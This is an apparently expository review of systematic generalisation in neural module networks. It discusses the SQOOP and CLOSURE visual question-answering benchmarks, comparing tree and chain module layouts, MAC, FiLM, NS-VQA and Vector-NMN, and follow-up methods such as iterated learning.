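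These results do not show whether modules fail in new combinations because of their layout, their parametrization or what passes between them. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this more directly. They found that modules connected as a tree generalised almost perfectly on SQOOP, but that one common type of module often failed on CLOSURE's new questions even with the correct programs.

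## SQOOP: the same modules wired as a tree or as a chain

In their 2018 paper on systematic generalisation, Bahdanau and colleagues used a test so simple that every question needs the same layout, which let them keep the modules fixed and change only the connections between them. Three modules that generalised almost perfectly when connected as a tree did little better than chance when connected as a chain.

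### One partner per object

The SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs) test uses images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing five characters, chosen from the 26 letters and ten digits, at random positions. Each yes-or-no question has the form X R Y, where X and Y are different characters and R is one of four relations: left of, right of, above or below. For example, "A left_of B" asks whether the A is to the left of the B. There are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

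The task imitates a common situation in ordinary language. Few people have ever been asked whether there is a violin under the car, but anyone who knows the words can check. To test for this ability, Bahdanau and colleagues gave each first object X a limited number of partners Y in training, and tested the networks on all the other pairs:

| Partners per first object | Training questions | Test questions | Training images per question |
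|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 4,896 | about 6,900 |
| 2 | 288 | 4,752 | about 3,500 |
| 4 | 576 | 4,464 | about 1,700 |
| 8 | 1,152 | 3,888 | about 870 |
| 18 | 2,592 | 2,448 | about 390 |
| 35 (control) | 5,040 | the same 5,040 | about 200 |

A network that fails on the hardest split has seen too little variety, not too few examples, since every training set has a million. If A is paired only with B, every training question that begins with A is about A and B, so a network can work out the second object from the first without reading it.

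Each character comes first in four training questions, so all of them are familiar. But their partners are random, so in the hardest split about 13 of the 36 characters can be expected never to come second. A network therefore also has to apply what it learned about a character that came first to cases where it comes second.

The images contain distractors to make "no" answers harder to guess. When the answer to "Is A left of B?" is no, the image still contains both A and B, along with a character to the right of A and another to the left of B. From left to right, the order might be 7, B, A, K. A network that only checks whether A is left of something, or whether something is left of B, will wrongly answer "yes".

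The distractors still leave a clue in A's position. In "yes" images, A is the left-hand member of a pair and is on average a third of the way across the image. In "no" images, it is third from the left in a row of four, on average about three-fifths of the way across. If the characters are spread evenly, a network that locates A and ignores B can answer about 73% of the questions correctly, so an error rate of 27% or more is no evidence that a network compares the two objects.

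### Three layouts for "Is A left of B?"

Each network has three modules, one for each word of the question. All three are of the same type, either Find or Residual, and a grid of zeros fills the second input when there is only one. If $x$ is the grid of image features and $f_A$ is the module for the word "A", the layouts are

$$\text{tree: } f_{\text{left}}\big(f_A(x, 0),\ f_B(x, 0)\big)$$
$$\text{chain: } f_{\text{left}}\big(f_B(f_A(x, 0),\ 0),\ 0\big)$$
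$$\text{chain with shortcuts: } f_{\text{left}}\big(f_B(f_A(x, x),\ x),\ x\big)$$

In the **tree**, $f_A$ and $f_B$ each process the image separately. If training goes well, $f_A$ produces a grid that marks where A is, and $f_B$ produces one that marks where B is. The module for "left" receives both grids and checks whether A's mark is to the left of B's.

In the **chain**, only $f_A$ receives the image. It passes a grid to $f_B$, which passes another to $f_{\text{left}}$. By the end, a single grid has to record the positions of both objects.

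The **chain with shortcuts** has the same order, but every module also receives the original image features.

If training paired A only with B, the test question "Is A left of C?" contains a new pair. In the tree, $f_A$ does not receive the second word, so its output is the same as it would be for a question about B. The module for C also does what it did in training when C came first. Only the relation module receives something new, a combination of two grids it was not trained on. If the grids mark positions in the same way for every character, the new combination does not matter, because whether one character is left of another depends only on their positions. Training on 36 different pairs also makes it easier for the relation module to learn one rule about positions than 36 separate rules.

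The modules don't have to use such a format. $f_A$ could pass on the identity of A as well as its position, and $f_{\text{left}}$ could learn to depend on that identity. The tree makes the general solution easy to find but does not rule out other solutions.

A more basic problem with the chain is that no later module receives the image, so $f_A$ must pass on B's position as well as A's. In the hardest split, $f_A$ is trained only on questions that pair A with B, so it can learn to discard every other character's position. When a test question pairs A with C, C's position may therefore be missing from the output of $f_A$. Shortcuts fix this by giving $f_C$ the image, so it can locate C directly. But $f_C$ must still process a grid from $f_A$, and in training it received grids only from the modules of characters whose partner was C. There is one such character on average, and often there are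 none.

This explanation is an inference from the wiring, but it fits another of Bahdanau and colleagues' results. When they trained the chain on all 5,040 questions, it learned them with little difficulty. In that case $f_A$ does have to preserve every character's position, since any of them might come next.

### Errors on unseen pairs

The table gives error rates on the hardest split, in per cent. The right-hand column comes from an earlier workshop version of the paper, in which Bahdanau and colleagues used slightly different data and training settings:

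| | Final paper | Workshop version |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, Residual modules | near 0 | 0.0 |
| Tree, Find modules | near 0 | 0.3 |
| MAC | 13.67 | 27.4 |
| FiLM | 34.73 | 33.4 |
| Chain, Residual modules | near 50 | 45.9 to 49.5 |
| Chain, Find modules | near 50 | 48.6 |

The range for the Residual chain covers three orders of the words, with the relation module first, in the middle or last, and none of them helped. All these chains answered at least 98.7% of their training examples correctly, so they had learned the training questions but could not generalise beyond them. In the final paper, five chains trained from different starting weights agreed with one another on the test questions only slightly more than chance (Fleiss' κ was 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their answers were close to random outside the training pairs.

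FiLM did somewhat better than the chain, but its error rate was above the 27% that a model could achieve using only the position of one object. The chain with shortcuts performed about as well as the generic models.

FiLM compresses the question into one vector, which may mix up the words, whereas each module in the tree depends on only one word. This difference cannot fully explain why the tree beats FiLM, because each module in the chain also depends on only one word, and the chain did even worse than FiLM. The modules also need to be connected in a suitable way.

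The relation network failed to learn SQOOP even in the control condition, where training covered every question, so its errors on new pairs are weak evidence of how it generalises. The workshop version provides slightly better evidence, because there the network answered 95.6% of the training examples in the hardest split correctly but only 63.1% of the test examples. It is unclear why the network could not learn the full task. It worked on a coarser grid than the other models, 8 by 8 cells instead of 16 by 16, which may have made close positions harder to tell apart.

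### More partners, not more pictures

The generic models improved with more partners per object. MAC's error rate fell from 13.67% with one partner to 9.21% with two and 0.53% with 18. In the control condition, both MAC and FiLM had error rates under 1%. Bahdanau and colleagues still counted them as failures, because some runs of each had error rates of about 2% even with 18 partners. That standard is strict but seems fair for a question this simple. Still, MAC and FiLM can handle new pairs quite well when training covers half of all pairs, and the tree's advantage is that it needs far fewer.

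The training set always had a million examples, so the improvement came from variety. Later work found similar results on other tasks. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two attributes of a single object, such as its shape and colour, and controlled how many values of one attribute appeared with each value of the other. Training on more combinations helped the networks with new ones, whereas more images of the same combinations did not. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that generate images.

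Uselis and colleagues also proved that two partners per value are enough for perfect generalisation if the network represents a combination as the sum of a vector for each part, so that "red square" is "red" plus "square". The networks they trained developed this structure only when the data were highly varied, so the theorem does not mean that two partners are enough in practice. The two attributes in the image-classification task also belong to one object, whereas SQOOP's questions relate two objects.

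### Can training find the tree?

The tree works because someone chose it. Bahdanau and colleagues next tested whether a network could discover the right layout from questions and answers alone. They gave it only two options, tree and chain, and a trainable probability $p$ of using the tree. The network runs the same modules in both layouts and averages the answers:

$$P(\text{yes}) = p\,P_{\text{tree}}(\text{yes}) + (1-p)\,P_{\text{chain}}(\text{yes})$$

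This is a much easier problem than the one facing the program generators of 2017, which had to search through an enormous number of programs with REINFORCE. Even so, the outcome depended heavily on where $p$ started:

| Modules | Starting $p$ | Error, 1 partner (%) | Final $p$, 1 partner | Error, 18 partners (%) | Final $p$, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 31.89 | 0.08 | 3.99 | 0.59 |
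| Residual | 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.1 | 47.54 | 0.00 | 5.11 | 0.02 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

When the tree and chain started with equal probability and each object had one partner in training, models with Find modules converged to the tree, while models with Residual modules did not settle on either layout. When the tree started at a probability of 0.1, neither kind of model learned to use it. Bahdanau and colleagues argue that the right layout would start much lower than 0.1 in a realistic task, because there would be far more than two possible layouts.

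The mathematics suggests why training gives so little guidance. Let $a_T$ and $a_C$ be the probabilities that the tree and the chain assign to the correct answer on a training example. Training tries to increase the logarithm of the average, and the effect of a small change in $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\log\big(p\,a_T + (1-p)\,a_C\big) = \frac{a_T - a_C}{p\,a_T + (1-p)\,a_C}$$

Once both layouts answer the training questions correctly, $a_T$ and $a_C$ are both close to 1 and this is close to zero. The chain would fail on new pairs, but training contains none, so nothing pushes $p$ towards the tree. Only the early phase of training matters, when one layout may still fit the data better than the other. A layout that starts with little weight is also at a disadvantage in this phase, because the modules adapt mostly to the layout that contributes more to the answer.

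With 18 partners the chain has a harder training set to fit, which would keep the tree ahead for longer. That may be why $p$, the probability of the tree, rose from 0.5 to 0.99 with Residual modules. Three of the five runs that started at 0.1 also ended with the tree. The result with Find modules in the same condition is harder to explain. The network was almost purely a chain, with $p$ at 0.02, and its error rate was only 5.11%, but Bahdanau and colleagues describe ordinary chains as failing dramatically with 18 partners.

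### How an undecided network made 1.64% errors

One Residual network in the table had an error rate of 1.64% but gave the tree a weight of only 0.56, so it seems to have generalised without choosing the right layout. To find out how, Bahdanau and colleagues tested its modules in each layout separately. The modules were right about 99% of the time when connected as a tree and about 60% when connected as a chain.

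The tree's answers outweighed the chain's. Suppose the tree is always right and both layouts are always certain. When the chain is wrong, the correct answer still receives a probability of 0.56, which is more than half, so the network gives it, but with less confidence. If the chain is wrong 40% of the time, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) is $0.4 \times -\ln 0.56 \approx 0.23$. The measured loss was 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the network that started at 0.9.

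This result supports the tree but is fragile. If the weight had settled at 0.44 instead of 0.56, a chain with confident predictions would have outweighed the tree. Something similar happened in the workshop version, which used a higher learning rate and fewer training steps. Starting from the same even odds, the Residual network's probability of using the tree fell to 0.026, and it answered only 57.0% of the test questions correctly. The method can't be said to have discovered the layout when ordinary training settings change the outcome this much.

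### Learning which word goes to which module

The hand-built tree also assigns each word to a module. Bahdanau and colleagues tested the effect of this assignment by keeping the tree but letting each Find module learn its own weighted average of the three word vectors. With one partner per object, the error rate averaged 27.19%, far higher than with fixed words. It dropped to 2.82% with two partners and 0.16% with 18.

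A blurred average does no harm in training when each object has one partner. If A always appears with B in training, a module that receives 60% of the vector for "A" and 40% of the vector for "B" can still learn to find A, because that mixture occurs whenever A comes first. For "Is A left of C?", it receives 60% "A" and 40% "C", a mixture that never occurred in training. If A has a second partner in training, the module has to find A in two different mixtures, so it is more likely to learn to ignore the other word.

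To measure how well a network separates the objects, they defined an attention quality

$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X, Y\}}\ \max_{k \in \{1, 2\}}\ \frac{\alpha_{k,w}}{1 - \alpha_{k,R}}$$

where $\alpha_{k,w}$ is the weight that module $k$ gives to word $w$. The denominator discounts any attention to the relation word. If each object word has a module to itself, $\kappa$ is 1, and if both modules attend only to X, it is 0. With one partner, good generalisation went together with high $\kappa$. With two partners, many networks generalised well at a $\kappa$ of about 0.6, so the separation no longer had to be so clean.

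MAC also learns which words to attend to at each step, and the same measure explains much of its uneven performance. Its error on the hardest split averaged 13.67%, but 3 of its 15 runs had an error of only about 0.5%, whereas every FiLM run had an error of around 30%. In the successful MAC runs, one cell concentrated on X and another on Y. MAC can therefore learn a systematic solution, but whether it does depends largely on its random starting weights.

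Doubling MAC's usual 12 cells to 24 reduced its average error from 13.67% to 9.11%, and doubling the size of its vectors reduced it to 4.62%. Bahdanau and colleagues do not consider these improvements significant, and they are right to be careful with five runs each and standard deviations of 5 to 10 points. Still, the larger drop is enough to suggest that MAC's size was part of the problem. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that often helps networks generalise, made the results worse at every strength they tried.

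Bahdanau and colleagues also built a version of MAC in which half the cells had to attend to X and the other half to Y. It did worse than the successful runs, so although good word attention is a sign of a systematic solution, imposing it does not produce one. The cells also have to learn where to look in the image, and the researchers suspect that the two kinds of attention interfere with each other during training.

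Comparing MAC with the learned-attention tree shows the effect of the fixed layout. With one partner, MAC had the lower average error. With two, which made the data slightly more varied, the tree layout made a good solution much more likely. Nine out of ten trees had error rates below 1%, compared with only one out of ten MAC networks. The tenth tree had an error rate of 26%, which accounts for nearly all of the trees' average error of 2.82%.

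### Did the designers give the tree the answer?

The experiment was arguably decided in advance, because people who understood the task built its structure into the network. In the workshop version, Bahdanau and colleagues called the tree's success "somewhat unsurprising" because its layout and parametrization contain so much prior knowledge. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), which also introduced a two-object version of SQOOP, reran FiLM, MAC and the tree on the five-object test. The tree again generalised best, but according to the paper, the results cannot be compared directly because only the module networks receive an optimal layout.

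The objection is sound for MAC and FiLM, which have to learn which symbol is the relation and which are the objects, while the tree's designers specified this in advance. It is much weaker against the comparison of tree and chain, because both have three modules of the same type, with the same words assigned to them, and only the connections differ. This comparison shows that layout alone can determine whether a network generalises, which the earlier work on CLEVR had not tested in this way.

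The size of the effect depends on which chain is compared with the tree. The plain chain has to pass everything through one grid, so part of its failure comes from losing information about the image rather than from the order of its steps. The chain with shortcuts keeps that information, which makes it a fairer comparison, and it still did far worse than the tree.

The objection matters more for practical use, because a single tree suits all 5,040 SQOOP questions, whereas a system for ordinary questions needs a different layout for each. The results on learned layouts suggest that training on answers alone will not reliably produce these layouts. Two later studies of learned structure found something similar. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated data from a known set of rules and gave networks one module per rule. When the networks had to learn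 which module to use, some modules took on several rules and others went unused. These networks beat a single large network by only a small margin, while networks given the correct assignment did clearly better, especially when there were many rules.

Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, tried to add the missing pressure towards good layouts. They borrowed the idea, from research on how languages evolve, that a language becomes more regular when each generation has to learn it from limited exposure. A program generator and a set of modules first train together. A new generator then learns from the old one's programs, but only briefly, so it tends to pick up the regular patterns and miss the quirks. The cycle then repeats.

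Vani and colleagues tested this on a version of SHAPES, training on seven kinds of question and testing on five others. With 20 ground-truth programs, their best design scored 60.5% on the new kinds of question after ordinary training and 85.8% after iterated learning. With 135 programs, the figures were 69.2% and 97.1%. The improvement is large, but the method still starts from some correct programs, and they say that learning good layouts in VQA without any remained infeasible.

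A more recent method learns the connections between individual neurons instead of choosing among whole layouts. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, gave every neuron a trainable position in space and connected only those that were close together. Training moves two neurons closer when a stronger connection between them would reduce the error. They tested the method on mathematical functions built from small steps, such as a tree in which each step combines two values. Across 32 randomly generated structures and training sets of different sizes, its average error was 27% lower than that of fully connected networks. So examples alone can reveal some useful structure. But the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the study measures how quickly a network learns, not how it handles new combinations.

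Some evidence also suggests that a network without a designed layout can learn the tree's relation step. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small Transformers to match captions such as "X is on the left of Y" to one-dimensional images of ten pixels. The networks learned to handle pairs of objects that had appeared only alone in training. In a simplified version, one part of the attention mechanism favoured whichever object was on the right. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed position's contribution to the attention, the network could no longer tell left from right.

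The tree was meant to encourage this behaviour, which here developed without one. However, the training data were much more varied than in SQOOP's hardest split. The analysed network was trained on pairs drawn from 15 objects, and each object appeared with all 14 others in both orders. Accuracy on new pairs also depended on how many different objects the training pairs included, while adding more arrangements of the same objects had little effect.

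## CLOSURE: familiar phrases in new combinations

Every SQOOP question has the same form, so SQOOP can only test familiar words in new pairs. In ordinary language, familiar phrases also appear in new kinds of sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this with CLOSURE, a set of questions about CLEVR images that they released in December 2019 and revised in 2020. The questions use CLEVR's vocabulary but combine familiar phrases in new ways. Networks that answered at least 97% of CLEVR's questions correctly often failed on CLOSURE, including module networks given the correct programs.

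### One phrase in seven new places

A CLEVR question can identify an object with a spatial phrase ("the cube left of the ball") or with a matching phrase, which gives a property it shares with another object ("the cube that is the same size as the ball"). Spatial phrases occur throughout CLEVR, but matching phrases never occur in questions that compare two objects, never combine with "and" or "or", and never contain or form part of a spatial phrase. Bahdanau and colleagues found seven places where replacing a spatial phrase with a matching one gives a question that CLEVR's generator could not have produced. They took the name CLOSURE from mathematics, where the closure of a set under an operation is everything the operation can produce from the set's members.

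A question of a kind that does occur in CLEVR is "How many things are spheres or cubes left of the red cylinder?" Its program is

`count(union(filter_shape(sphere, scene()), filter_shape(cube, relate(left, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, filter_color(red, scene()))))))))`

The CLOSURE counterpart is "How many things are spheres or cubes that are the same size as the red cylinder?", with the program

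`count(union(filter_shape(sphere, scene()), filter_shape(cube, same_size(unique(filter_shape(cylinder, filter_color(red, scene()))))))))`

The two programs differ in only one function. Suppose a large red cylinder stands to the right of a small blue sphere, a small brown cube and a large grey cube. Both programs collect the sphere in their first branch. In the second branch, the CLEVR program keeps both cubes and returns 3, while the CLOSURE program keeps only the large cube and returns 2. English also allows a reading in which the sphere has to be large, but CLEVR's own "or" questions use the same reading as these programs.

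The seven kinds of question look like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| "And" | What is the color of the ball that is behind the cube and is the same size as the cylinder? |
| "Or" | How many things are spheres or cubes that are the same size as the red cylinder? |
| "Or" with a spatial phrase | How many things are balls behind the cylinder or cubes that are the same size as the red ball? |
| Spatial inside matching | Is there a ball that is the same color as the thing behind the cube? |
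| Matching inside spatial | Is there a ball behind the thing that is the same color as the cube? |
| Comparison | There is another ball that is the same size as the red ball; does it have the same color as the cube? |
| Comparison with a spatial phrase | There is another ball that is the same size as the red ball; does it have the same color as the cube behind the cylinder? |

The test set has 3,600 questions of each kind. For each kind, Bahdanau and colleagues also measured accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions, so that the generalisation gap reflects the new combination and not the question's length or difficulty. *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (2024) still reports results on the benchmark by kind of question.

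### Results without further training

These are the accuracies, in per cent, of networks trained only on CLEVR:

| | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| "Or" | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 |
| "Or" with a spatial phrase | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 |
| Spatial inside matching | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Matching inside spatial | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| Comparison | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 |
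| Comparison with a spatial phrase | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 |

On the closest CLEVR questions, all three scored at least 91%, except that FiLM scored 75.0% on "or" with a spatial phrase. The drops are worse than they look because guessing scores well on some of these tests. The answers to "or" questions are 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so FiLM's 34.4% is about chance. On comparisons, which have yes or no answers, MAC's 65% is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 99% it scored on the matching CLEVR questions. Guessing on "and" questions would score about 36% if they ask about colour, shape, size and material equally often, so NS-VQA is at chance there.

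All three networks had almost no trouble with one kind of question, in which a spatial phrase is nested inside a matching phrase, so they had not simply memorised CLEVR's templates.

Scores varied widely between training runs, which the averages do not show. MAC's ten runs all scored about 98.5% on CLEVR, but their scores on "and" questions had a standard deviation of 25 points. As on SQOOP, which solution MAC finds depends largely on chance. Scores also depend on the implementation. Hudson and Manning's original code for MAC scored 57.8% on "or" questions and 77.1% on "and" questions, whereas the version in the table scored 75.2% and 63.7%. Ranking designs by differences of this size would be unwise.

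A flaw in the test accounts for little of the failure. In *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) pointed out that questions with a matching phrase inside a spatial one are ambiguous. In the example above, either the ball or the thing in front of it could be the same colour as the cube, but CLOSURE accepts only the second reading. When Bogin and colleagues reran the networks and accepted either reading, provided a network used it consistently, MAC averaged 72.4% over all seven tests, compared with 73.8% originally, and FiLM averaged 60.1%, compared with 56.9%.

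### Wrong programs

NS-VQA runs its programs with ordinary code, and it answered all of the comparable CLEVR questions correctly. CLOSURE uses the same kind of images, so NS-VQA's errors there must come almost entirely from its program generator. Even training on all 700,000 of CLEVR's ground-truth programs did not teach the generator to translate "and" and "or" questions that contain matching phrases. The generator probably mistranslates more questions than NS-VQA gets wrong, because a wrong program can return the right answer by luck.

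Herzig and Berant (2020), in *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*, replaced each image with an exact description of the scene. They trained five program generators that, like NS-VQA's, write a program one symbol at a time. All five scored 100% on CLEVR, but between 51% and 64% on CLOSURE. Word vectors from ELMo, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, raised the basic generator's score on CLOSURE from 59.5% to 64.2%. Generators built on BERT and BART, two other pretrained models, scored lower than the basic one, as did a generator with a grammar that ruled out invalid programs. A sixth network predicted the answer directly from the question and the scene description, without writing a program. It scored 99.8% on CLEVR and 63.3% on CLOSURE, so a network can fail on these questions even when it doesn't have to recognise objects in an image.

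Herzig and Berant's own parser instead predicts, for every stretch of words in the question, whether the words name a function or value, join two smaller meanings, or contribute nothing. A search then finds the most probable tree that fits these predictions, and fixed rules assemble the program from the bottom up. In "cubes that are the same size as the red cylinder", the parser can build the meaning of "the red cylinder", join it to "same size" and join the result to "cubes". It can do this whether or not the word "or" comes earlier in the sentence.

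This parser scored 98.8% on CLOSURE after training on 10,000 examples, while the others were trained on 695,000. It used a small hand-made dictionary, without which it scored 88.6%, and rules about which functions accept which inputs. It also assumes that each part of the program corresponds to a phrase in the question, which holds far better for CLEVR's language than for everyday English.

### Modules that fail with the right program

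If translation were the only problem, a module network would succeed once it had the correct program. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this with Johnson and colleagues' modules, which they call Tensor-NMN because each module outputs a tensor, here a full grid of image features. They compared these with Vector-NMN, a new design whose modules each output a single vector.

| | Tensor-NMN, predicted program | Tensor-NMN, correct program | Vector-NMN, predicted program | Vector-NMN, correct program |
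|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 37.6 | 64.9 | 32.5 | 86.3 |
| "Or" | 34.1 | 44.8 | 64.9 | 91.5 |
| "Or" with a spatial phrase | 25.5 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 88.6 |
| Matching inside spatial | 79.8 | 79.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Comparison | 89.2 | 90.7 | 95.3 | 98.5 |

With correct programs, Tensor-NMN averaged 73.8% over all seven tests, the same as MAC, which uses no programs. Tensor-NMN scored 44.8% on "or" questions, against 94.4% on the closest CLEVR questions. Vector-NMN's gap on "or" questions was about one point. It fell well short of its CLEVR accuracy only on "and" questions, by 12 points. Both Tensor-NMN and Vector-NMN score about 98% on CLEVR itself.

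Both kinds of failure contribute to the accuracy gap. On "or" questions, replacing the predicted programs with correct ones raised Vector-NMN's accuracy by 27 points and nearly closed the gap. The same change raised Tensor-NMN's accuracy by 11 points, and most of the gap remained.

### How Vector-NMN works

A Vector-NMN module applies FiLM's scales and shifts to the image features, but computes them from the current step of the program and the results of earlier steps. If $x$ is the grid of image features, $e_p$ a learned vector for the function $p$, and $h_L$ and $h_R$ the outputs of the modules that feed into this one, the module computes

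$$(\gamma_1, \beta_1, \gamma_2, \beta_2) = \mathrm{MLP}([e_p;\, h_L;\, h_R])$$
$$\tilde h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(U_1 * (\gamma_1 \odot x + \beta_1)\big)$$
$$\tilde h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(U_2 * (\gamma_2 \odot \tilde h_1 + \beta_2) + x\big)$$
$$h = \mathrm{maxpool}(\tilde h_2)$$

The filters $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the same in every module. The version in the experiments repeats the two middle steps before pooling. For `same_size` in the example about the red cylinder, the calculation could go like this:

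1. The module receives a vector from the earlier steps that describes the red cylinder. It joins this to its own vector for `same_size`, with zeros in place of the missing second input.
2. Small networks turn the result into scales and shifts. Because the incoming vector records that the cylinder is large, they can strengthen the channels that respond to large objects.
3. The convolutions apply these scales and shifts to the original image features, so that the large objects stand out.
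4. Max pooling keeps the highest value of each channel and discards the rest. On a 14 by 14 grid, it keeps one number in 196. The resulting vector goes to `filter_shape(cube)`.

In Tensor-NMN, only the `scene` module receives the image, so the grids passed between modules have to carry everything that later modules need. Every Vector-NMN module receives the image, so the vector passed to it only has to specify what to look for.

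### Is the smaller output what helps?

Vector-NMN differs from Tensor-NMN in several ways, so Bahdanau and colleagues tested two intermediate designs. One was Tensor-NMN with the image supplied to every module. The other also shared its filters among all modules and used scales and shifts, as Vector-NMN does, but left out the pooling. Both were less accurate on the new questions than on CLEVR, so access to the image and shared filters are not enough to prevent the drop. Bahdanau and colleagues conclude that max pooling is a key cause of the improvement.

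They argue that a large output leaves too much room for information that only suits familiar programs. The "or" example supports this. In CLEVR, `filter_shape` often follows `same_size`, and `union` often follows `filter_shape`, so no module in the new program receives input from an unfamiliar neighbour. If `filter_shape` passed on only a set of cubes, the input to `union` would not show that `same_size` had come earlier. Tensor-NMN's failure therefore suggests that the grids carry traces of earlier steps, and that `union` depends on them.

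However, the experiment does not quite isolate the effect of pooling, because the two designs also fuse earlier results with the image differently. In the design without pooling, each module attaches the previous output to the image features, whereas Vector-NMN uses that output to compute scales and shifts. The design without pooling was also a weaker network in general, scoring 94.8% on CLEVR.

Later work found a way to generalise better without shrinking the output. Akula, Jampani and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Visual Reasoning via Language Guided Neural Module Networks*, kept modules that output full grids, but let the whole question and the image influence every convolution. An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring cells $i$ and $j$ with fixed weights. Theirs multiplies each weight by

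$$\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g_i - g_j\rVert^2\big)$$

where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are guidance vectors that a separate network computes from the image, the question and the module's own argument, such as "red". Cells with similar guidance affect each other fully, and cells with different guidance hardly at all. With predicted programs, this network scored 88.0% on CLOSURE, compared with 59.8% for ordinary tensor modules and 71.0% for Vector-NMN. Without the question in the guidance it scored 78.8%, and without the image 80.2%.

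A vector output is therefore one of several remedies. It is less clear whether Akula and colleagues made the modules themselves more reusable. In their comparison, NS-VQA, which runs its programs exactly, scored 76.4%. Their network scored 12 points higher with a similar kind of program generator, but it may be using the question directly to correct wrong programs.

### Why the same modules succeeded on SQOOP

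Tensor-valued modules generalised almost perfectly on SQOOP when Bahdanau and colleagues connected them as a tree. CLOSURE's programs are also chains and trees of the right shape, but similar modules failed to generalise there. The CLOSURE paper leaves explaining this discrepancy to future work.

Part of the explanation may be how far information travels through the modules. In SQOOP's tree, each object module receives only the image and passes its output straight to the relation module, so there are no earlier steps to leave traces in that output. The relation module also receives the output of all 36 object modules during training, which encourages a common format. In CLEVR, the result of `same_size` never reaches `union` during training, so the two modules are not trained to use a compatible format. Tensor-NMN did much better on comparisons, where `unique` and `query_color` come between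 the matching phrase and the final step and may filter out some of the traces. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has tested it directly.

SQOOP's images may also have made the task easier. In another version, the images contain only the two objects in question, so the modules have less varied images to learn from. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* treats this version as the harder test for the same tree.

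A vector is not always the better output. Vani and colleagues found that Vector-NMN performed very poorly on their version of SHAPES. They suspect that those questions need detailed positions, which pooling discards. Their best results on SHAPES came from a hybrid that, like Vector-NMN, shares filters and uses scales and shifts, but outputs a full grid. On CLEVR, the hybrid had no advantage over Vector-NMN.

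### Learning from 252 new examples

A network that fails on a new kind of question might need only a few examples to learn it. Bahdanau and colleagues continued training networks already trained on CLEVR, adding 36 questions of each CLOSURE kind, 252 in all, repeated 300 times and mixed with the original training set. For the program-based models, they tried supplying the correct programs for the new questions, and separately tried supplying only the answers and using REINFORCE to search for the programs.

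| | "And" | "Or" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA, with programs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NS-VQA, answers only | 51.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Vector-NMN, with programs | 87.8 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Vector-NMN, answers only | 40.8 | 92.4 | 98.4 |
| MAC | 93.0 | 91.3 | 80.7 |

On six of the seven tests, the program-based models matched or nearly matched their CLEVR accuracy, even without the new programs. Vector-NMN's final scores were barely higher than its scores with correct programs before it received any new examples, so the 252 questions mainly improved the program generator.

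On "and" questions, the search usually failed because REINFORCE can reward a program only after sampling it, and the generator gave the correct programs such a low probability that training never sampled them. Under the published settings, training tries about 350,000 programs for "and" questions if it samples one per question, so a program with a probability of one in ten million would most likely never come up.

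MAC does not generate programs, and each new example changes its weights directly. Its accuracy on "and" questions rose from 63.7% to 93.0%, higher than Vector-NMN's even with correct programs. But it remained 3 to 19 points below its CLEVR accuracy on every test except the one it had already passed, and it did worst on comparisons. A program generator can learn from thirty-six examples which known steps to combine, whereas MAC has to learn a new behaviour from them.

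### Getting better programs from less supervision

Vani and colleagues applied iterated learning, in which each new program generator learns only briefly from the programs of the last, to CLEVR with just 100 ground-truth programs. Training new modules takes more than a day, so they replaced only the generator in each generation and kept the modules. These are the accuracies on CLOSURE:

| | Tensor-NMN, ordinary training | Tensor-NMN, iterated | Vector-NMN, ordinary training | Vector-NMN, iterated |
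|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 27.8 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| "Or" | 32.7 | 48.1 | 36.7 | 56.3 |
| Matching inside spatial | 73.9 | 94.1 | 89.4 | 93.6 |
| Comparison | 79.3 | 85.1 | 66.0 | 87.3 |
| Average of all seven | 57.0 | 67.7 | 59.9 | 70.3 |

The method raised both averages by more than ten points. With iterated learning and 100 programs, Tensor-NMN did slightly better than Bahdanau and colleagues' version, which averaged 64.5% with a generator trained on all 700,000 programs. But scores on "and" questions did not improve, and scores on "or" questions varied by more than 20 points between runs. A preference for regular programs evidently helps only when the generator already produces nearly the right program.

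Vani and colleagues also tried the method on GQA's photographs. With 4,000 programs, Vector-NMN scored 45.5% after ordinary training and 48.0% after iterated learning, close to the 48.6% it reached with 943,000 programs. Even when given correct programs during the test, it scored only 55.6%, so most of its errors on photographs are not caused by wrong programs.

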